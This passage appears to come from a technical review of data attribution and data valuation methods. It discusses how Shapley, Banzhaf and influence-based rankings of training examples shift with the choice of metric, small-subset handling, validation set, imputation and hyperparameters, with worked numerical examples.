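Switching to log-odds and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens raised Grad-Dot's recall from 0.01 to 1.00 in one test with distractors and fifty documents per fact. Across six methods, the two changes improved average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points. But the best number of tokens varied between tasks, and someone who doesn't already know the right answers has no obvious way to choose it.

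Yu and colleagues also tested replacing the loss with log-odds on real facts from a version of FTRACE. They removed the highest-ranked documents, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. With the largest removal, log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Using log-odds and keeping only the top tokens increased it from 7% to 23% for Grad-Dot and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The changes therefore also help find text that the answers depend on, although keeping only the top tokens mattered much less here than with the invented facts.

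Scores for whole documents can cause the same problem when developers use them to remove toxic text. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and colleagues on a small language model. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence on toxic outputs reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Keeping the documents but penalising the model for learning roughly 2% of the tokens cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its original level, with little loss of fluency.

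## How far the rankings depend on the evaluator's choices

Yu and colleagues changed which documents an attribution method ranked highest by replacing the usual loss with log-odds, without changing the model or its training data. Data values similarly depend on the choice of performance measure, validation set, data cleaning and method settings, and several options are often equally defensible. OpenDataVal fixes these choices in advance, so its results can't show whether an example would keep its rank under different choices.

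### Accuracy or F1

In *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-Based Data Valuation*, Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025) compared the rankings that result when the utility is a classifier's accuracy, its F1 score for the positive class, or its log-loss, which depends on the probability it gives to the right label. They took 100 training and 50 evaluation examples from each of eight two-class datasets and trained logistic regressions. They added training examples in the same random orders for every metric, so sampling noise explains little of the difference between two rankings.

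The table gives Kendall correlations. This is the share of pairs of examples that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. At 0.5, a quarter of the pairs are in opposite orders, and below zero, more than half are.

| Dataset | Accuracy and F1, Shapley | Accuracy and F1, Banzhaf | Accuracy and log-loss, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.59 |
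| wind | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| pol | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| heart | 0.64 | 0.96 | −0.04 |
| cpu | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 2dplanes | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| titanic | −0.19 | 0.94 | −0.53 |
| credit | −0.47 | 0.87 | −0.59 |

On the credit data, switching from accuracy to F1 reversed the order of almost three quarters of the pairs. Beta Shapley values behaved much like Shapley values. Banzhaf rankings were more stable on every dataset except pol, but not for every metric. On the breast data, the correlation between Banzhaf rankings under accuracy and under log-loss was only 0.18.

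The rankings by accuracy and F1 probably differ partly because of very small subsets. Tamine and colleagues set each classifier's cut-off so that its share of positive predictions matched the share of positive labels in the training data. If that share had been the same for every subset, both metrics would have depended only on the number of true positives and would have produced identical rankings. The rankings differed, so the number of positive predictions must have varied, as it would if the cut-off followed the mix of classes in each subset. That mix varies most when a subset has only a few examples.

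### Utilities as directions

Tamine and colleagues also propose a measure of how easily a ranking changes. Let $t(S)$ be the share of evaluation examples that the classifier correctly predicts as positive, and $q(S)$ the share it predicts as positive, rightly or wrongly. Accuracy equals $2t-q$ plus a constant. Semivalues are linear in the utility, so the values for accuracy follow from those for $t$ and $q$:

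$$\phi_{\text{acc}}(i)=2\,\phi_t(i)-\phi_q(i)$$

Each training example is a point in a plane, with coordinates $\phi_t(i)$ and $\phi_q(i)$, and each utility is a direction, here $(2,-1)$. The ranking is the order of the points along that direction. As the direction turns, pairs of points swap places in the ranking. The robustness measure $R_p$ is the average angle the direction must turn before $p$ pairs have swapped, divided by 45°, the largest possible average, which occurs when all the points lie on one line.

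A hundred examples form 4,950 pairs, so 500 swaps affect about a tenth of them. For Shapley values on the titanic data, $R_{500}$ was 0.058, or an average turn of 2.6°. For Banzhaf values it was 0.44, or 20°. For comparison, accuracy and recall are about 27° apart. On the titanic data, an example's effects on $t$ and $q$ agree best in medium-sized subsets, which the Banzhaf value weights most heavily. On the breast data, the effects agree about equally well at all subset sizes, and the Banzhaf value has little advantage.

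$R_p$ takes little computation once the values are known, but it indicates only roughly how much any particular switch matters, because it averages over all directions, including some that nobody would defend, such as rewarding positive predictions whether or not they are right. F1 is also not a linear combination of $t$ and $q$. The approximation Tamine and colleagues use for such metrics turns F1 into a multiple of $t$, which would make it rank examples exactly as recall does. On the titanic data, however, the Shapley ranking for accuracy correlated at 0.77 with the ranking for recall and at −0.19 with the one for F1.

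On a fixed test set, $R^2$ is a decreasing linear function of mean squared error, so the two metrics should always give a robustness of 1. In the regression results, however, the reported figure for Shapley values on California house prices is 0.70. Something besides the choice of metric must have affected the values, perhaps the rule for ending a sampling pass early, which can take effect at different points for different metrics.

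The rankings also depend on the classifier. Tamine and colleagues kept accuracy as the metric and replaced logistic regression with a small neural network on four of the datasets. The Spearman correlations between the old and new Shapley rankings were 0.62 to 0.82. On three of the four datasets, this change altered the ranking at least as much as switching from accuracy to F1 did, though some of the change reflects the network's random training. Only the titanic data clearly support their conclusion that the classifier matters less than the metric.

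### Subsets too small to train on

Computing semivalues also requires assigning a utility to subsets that nobody would use to train a model. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, give the example of an ordinary linear regression with 100 features, which has no unique solution with fewer than 100 examples. An analyst could use a regularised regression for the smaller subsets, or give them the same utility as the empty set. Neither choice changes the model trained on all the data. By default, OpenDataVal ignores subsets of fewer than five examples, whatever the dataset or classifier.

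A case with three training examples shows how this choice can reverse ranks. Suppose 60% of the validation examples belong to class A and 40% to class B. Training examples $a$ and $c$ belong to class A, and $b$ belongs to class B. A classifier trained on only one class always predicts that class, so the utility is 0.6 for $a$, for $c$, and for the two together, but 0.4 for $b$ alone. The empty set has utility 0.6, the accuracy of always predicting the more common class, A. Suppose also that the utility is 0.8 for $a$ and $b$, 0.7 for $b$ and $c$, and 0.9 for all three.

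One analyst trains on single examples and keeps the 0.4. The Shapley value of $b$ is then

$$\frac{0.4-0.6}{3}+\frac{0.8-0.6}{6}+\frac{0.7-0.6}{6}+\frac{0.9-0.6}{3}=0.083$$

Another evaluator considers one example too few to train on and so gives every one-example set the same utility as the empty set. This makes the first term zero and raises the value of $b$ to 0.15.

| Example | Value if single examples count | Value if single examples are treated as empty |
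|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0.133 | 0.100 |
| $b$ | 0.083 | 0.150 |
| $c$ | 0.083 | 0.050 |

Example $b$ moves from joint last to first. The leave-one-out values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 in both cases, because they don't involve subsets of one example. Banzhaf values would also swap $a$ and $b$ here, but with hundreds of training examples they give tiny subsets almost no weight.

Diehl and Wilson measured this effect on five real datasets. They varied the size below which a subset counts as empty, up to a tenth of the training set, and recorded each example's highest and lowest Shapley values. They scaled the values so that the average example receives one unit of payment. On a credit dataset, the payment for the median example could vary by about five units, and for some examples by up to 15. These ranges run from the lowest payment to the highest, so the payments under two cutoffs picked at random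 would usually differ less.

Diehl and Wilson also switched between metrics that always agree on which of two models is better, such as the mean squared error and its square root. Reducing the squared error from 4 to 1 counts four times as much as reducing it from 1 to 0.25, but after taking square roots it counts only twice as much. The switch therefore changes how much credit an example gets for improving a bad model compared with a good one. It can't change the leave-one-out ranking, because leave-one-out scores compare every reduced set with the same full set.

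Changing the treatment of small subsets shifted Shapley ranks more than any other choice did, but it hardly moved Banzhaf ranks. The two were about equally unstable under the other choices. These shifts affected data cleaning less than their size might suggest. When an analyst drops the lowest-valued 10% of examples, the choice of utility decides the outcome for 2 to 5% of the dataset, so at least half of the dropped examples would be dropped under any of the options.

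### Choosing the utility that pays best

If the values determine payments, whoever computes them can favour someone by choosing among defensible utilities. In the three-example case, treating a set of one example as empty raises the share of the total that goes to $b$'s owner from 28% to 50%.

Diehl and Wilson show that finding the most favourable option often takes little extra computation. Changing how small subsets are treated alters only the marginal contributions that involve them, so someone who has stored the sampled utilities can try every threshold without training another model.

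Uncertain costs are just as easy to exploit. Suppose the utility is the true positive rate minus $w$ times the false positive rate, where $w$ expresses how costly a false alarm is. The total value of a group of examples is then

$$\sum_{i\in P}\phi_{\text{TP}}(i)-w\sum_{i\in P}\phi_{\text{FP}}(i)$$

This is linear in $w$, so group $P$ does best at one end of the defensible range. The valuer needs to compute the two sums only once.

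Diehl and Wilson also tested 100 random groups, each a tenth of the dataset. The valuer could still raise a group's total payment, because some members' losses did not cancel out others' gains. An honest valuer can use the same search to publish the range of payments each supplier might have received.

### A different validation set

Changing the validation set can change the values even if the metric stays the same. In *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, Shen, Yang and Liu (2026) added random noise to the validation inputs and computed nearest-neighbour Shapley values with five neighbours. On artificial data and a credit card dataset, the average value fell, the values moved closer together, and fewer of them were positive.

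The average falls because Shapley values add up to the total gain in utility, which shrinks if the nearest-neighbour classifier does worse on the noisy inputs. Shen and colleagues attribute the other changes to a reshuffling of neighbours. Noise can move a validation example so that different training examples become its nearest neighbours and share the credit or blame.

The effect of noise depends on where the validation examples lie. In tests with one validation example, noise greatly reduced the spread of the values when the example was near the boundary between the classes, but not when it was far away. In tests with two, the number of positive values fell most when both were far from the boundary. These tests illustrate the mechanism, but they used too few validation examples to show how large each effect usually is.

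Shen and colleagues report the spread and sign of the values, not their ranks. If noise multiplied every value by the same factor, the ranking would stay the same. Changes in sign would still matter to someone who deletes every example with a negative value.

The proportion of boundary examples, however, can reverse ranks without any noise. A training example's value is a weighted average:

$$\phi(i)=\lambda\,s_B(i)+(1-\lambda)\,s_N(i)$$

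Here $\lambda$ is the share of validation examples near the boundary, and $s_B$ and $s_N$ are the training example's average values for validation examples near the boundary and away from it. Suppose one training example has $s_B=0.02$ and $s_N=0$, and another has $s_B=0$ and $s_N=0.01$. The first ranks higher if more than a third of the validation examples are near the boundary, and the second ranks higher if less than a third are.

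Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the boundary and non-boundary parts separately, then shifts all the values. On six real datasets, the corrected values had nearly the same spread and share of positive values as those from the clean validation set. This is weak evidence that the correction works, because the scale and shift are set by matching these same two quantities. The correction also requires the values from the clean validation set, and someone who has those can use them directly.

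### Filling in missing data

People usually clean a dataset before they compute values for its examples. Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, tested one common cleaning step, the treatment of missing entries. They deleted 1, 10 or 30% of the entries in one or two columns of nine complete tables and repaired the tables in twelve ways. Some methods removed the affected rows or columns, while others filled the gaps, for example with the column's average or with predictions from the other columns.

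One test, with 30% of the entries missing, compared removing the affected columns with predicting the missing entries. The two Shapley rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.32, so about a third of the pairs of examples changed order. Removing a column takes information away from the classifier, so this comparison is more drastic than one between two ways of filling the gaps. The Shapley values were also sampling estimates, so even two runs on identical data would not have agreed perfectly.

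Naggita and LaChance describe the changes in rank as statistically significant, with p-values below 0.05. But a Kendall correlation is usually tested for a difference from zero, not from 1, so a small p-value for a positive correlation shows that the two rankings agree more than chance would explain.

Examples from rare classes sometimes received most of the lowest values. In a tabular dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs had succeeded, and Shapley values tended to be lower for the failures. Dropping the lowest-valued examples therefore left an even smaller share of failures in the data. Class-wise Shapley largely removed the difference in values between the two classes.

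Naggita and LaChance conclude that such values are unsuitable for setting prices, partly because a buyer who controls the cleaning could push prices down. For other uses, they propose publishing a card alongside each set of data values. The card has six parts: an introduction, a flowchart showing when the valuation takes place, the data, the method, the resulting values, and a statement of ethical issues and recommendations.

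Their sample card covers 1,600 handwritten digits, valued with a gradient-based approximation of Data Shapley. It records how they filled the gaps, which classifier and metric they used, and that the values ran from −0.016 to 0.018. It also includes a warning that keeping the top 80% of the examples lowered accuracy and removed too many 3s, 4s, 5s and 6s. Readers can see these choices but still can't tell how the ranks would change under others. Adding each example's highest and lowest rank across a few reasonable alternatives would show this.

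### Settings of attribution methods

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied several attribution methods' own settings on MNIST digits, a two-class version of CIFAR-10 and Wikipedia text. They computed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 50 retrained models for each test.

A setting called regularisation had one of the largest effects. Influence functions divide by the curvature of the loss, and many directions in a neural network's parameter space have almost no curvature. To avoid dividing by nearly zero, most versions add a constant $\lambda$ to every curvature. Suppose the gradients of one training example and the output have a product of 0.5 in a direction with curvature 1, and the gradients of another example and the output have a product of 0.001 in a direction with curvature 0.000001. Without $\lambda$, these directions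 contribute 0.5 to the first example's score and 1,000 to the second's. With $\lambda = 0.1$, they contribute about 0.45 and 0.01, so the first contribution becomes the larger one.

| $\lambda$ | Score of the first example | Score of the second example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 9.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The larger constant reverses their order. In one of the experiments, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the LDS of an influence function.

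Settings also interact. Park and colleagues found that TRAK's LDS sometimes fell when the method compressed the gradients less, although less compression preserves more information. Wang and colleagues attributed this to too little regularisation, and with enough of it, less compression gave better results. Taking the gradients after five passes through the data worked best for MNIST but poorly for the CIFAR images, and more training sometimes lowered the LDS.

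Ordinary tuning would require retrained models, and someone who could afford those would have less need for the method. Wang and colleagues therefore derive a way to choose $\lambda$ from the original model alone. Let $s_j$ be the estimated curvature in direction $j$ and $g_j$ the output's gradient in that direction. They compute

$$\xi(\lambda)=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1t_3}},\qquad t_k=\sum_j\frac{s_j\,g_j^2}{(s_j+\lambda)^k}$$

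This ratio lies between 0 and 1. If $\lambda$ is much larger than all the curvatures, it has about the same effect in every direction and the ratio is close to 1. If $\lambda$ is tiny and the curvatures differ widely, the ratio is low. According to the theory, a higher $\lambda$ improves a measure closely related to the LDS as long as $\xi$ is below a threshold that can't be computed without retraining. Wang and colleagues replace that threshold with 0.5 and choose the $\lambda$ that brings the average $\xi$ closest to it. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well.

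They tested the rule in six settings, including an image network and a model that generates music. It generally gave a much better LDS than no regularisation and often came close to the best possible. It also worked for TRAK, although the theory covers a different version of the influence function. However, the rule sets only one of the hyperparameters, and a good LDS doesn't guarantee that the same training examples stay at the top of the ranking. Because one setting can cause a threefold change, a comparison of two methods at their default settings may reflect the defaults more than the methods.

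### Estimation error

Two estimates of the same Shapley value can differ because they use different random samples. More computation reduces this error, but the evaluator still has to choose which utility to use. In the case with three examples, both sets of values were exact, yet a different example ranked first in each.

Estimation error is hard to measure because the exact values are unavailable for large datasets. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* offers an approximate reference. It considers $I$ data owners and follows the value of one of them as $I$ grows. A single training example is the special case of an owner with one example. Adding a dataset to those of $k$ other owners changes the overall mix of data by roughly $1/k$, so its marginal contribution shrinks at about that rate. Averaging over all values of $k$ gives

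$$\phi_i\approx\frac{n_i\,c_i}{\bar n}\cdot\frac{1}{I}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac{1}{I-1}\Big)$$

Here $n_i$ is the size of owner $i$'s dataset, $\bar n$ is the average size, and $c_i$ measures how far that dataset shifts the mix in a direction that matters to the utility. The value shrinks in proportion to $\log I/I$, so an error that looks small may be large compared with the value. If $n_i=\bar n$ and $c_i=0.1$, the value is about 0.0052 with 100 owners and 0.00075 with 1,000. An error of 0.0005 is then 10% of the value with 100 owners and 67% with 1,000.

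The paper compares three estimators with this reference on artificial data with 50 to 3,500 owners. All three came closer to the reference as the number of owners grew. But the reference has its own error, which shrinks relative to the value only as $1/\log I$, so it roughly halves between 50 owners and 3,500. Even a very accurate estimator would appear wrong by the size of this error, so the reference can reveal large errors but can't reliably rank good estimators.

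The theory also assumes a smooth utility that depends only on the mix of data, not on the amount. Doubling every dataset would not change such a utility, but a real classifier often improves with more data of the same kind.

### Which choices a purpose can settle

A training example's rank can change without indicating a fault, because a score measures the example's value for a stated purpose, and different purposes can require different rankings. For example, a bank that mainly wants to catch fraud should value its training examples differently from one that mainly wants to avoid false alarms. Diehl and Wilson accept that sensitivity to the metric is an unavoidable part of the task.

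The purpose doesn't determine every choice, however. Neither bank will ever use a model trained on three examples, so neither has an obvious reason to prefer one treatment of tiny subsets over another. It is a stronger objection to a value that it depends on an arbitrary choice like this than that it changes with the metric, when the change of metric reflects a real difference in aims.

Some rankings barely depend on the choice of performance metric. $R_{500}$ between the mean squared error and the mean absolute error was 0.99 for Shapley, Beta Shapley and Banzhaf values on two of the three regression datasets that Tamine and colleagues tested. But a stable ranking isn't necessarily useful. Volume-based Shapley uses no performance metric, so changing the metric can't affect it, yet it did no better than random values in OpenDataVal.

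The results of a benchmark with one utility and one validation set apply to that combination. In the first table of this section, Shapley values computed with accuracy and with F1 have a correlation of 0.38 on 2dplanes and 0.67 on pol, two of the datasets in OpenDataVal. The ranks of individual examples in that benchmark may therefore depend a good deal on its use of accuracy. The order of the methods could still be stable, because two rankings can disagree about the correctly labelled examples and still put the same planted errors at the bottom. Jiang and colleagues repeated each experiment 50 times, but this can't show whether the order would hold under another metric, since every repetition uses the same one.

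Rerunning the comparison with other metrics and validation sets would show how far the rankings depend on these choices, often with little extra computation. Data Banzhaf, AME and the subsampling influence method can reuse their trained models because only the evaluation changes, and KNN Shapley trains no models. Data-OOB's values would stay the same, since it uses neither a validation set nor the chosen metric.
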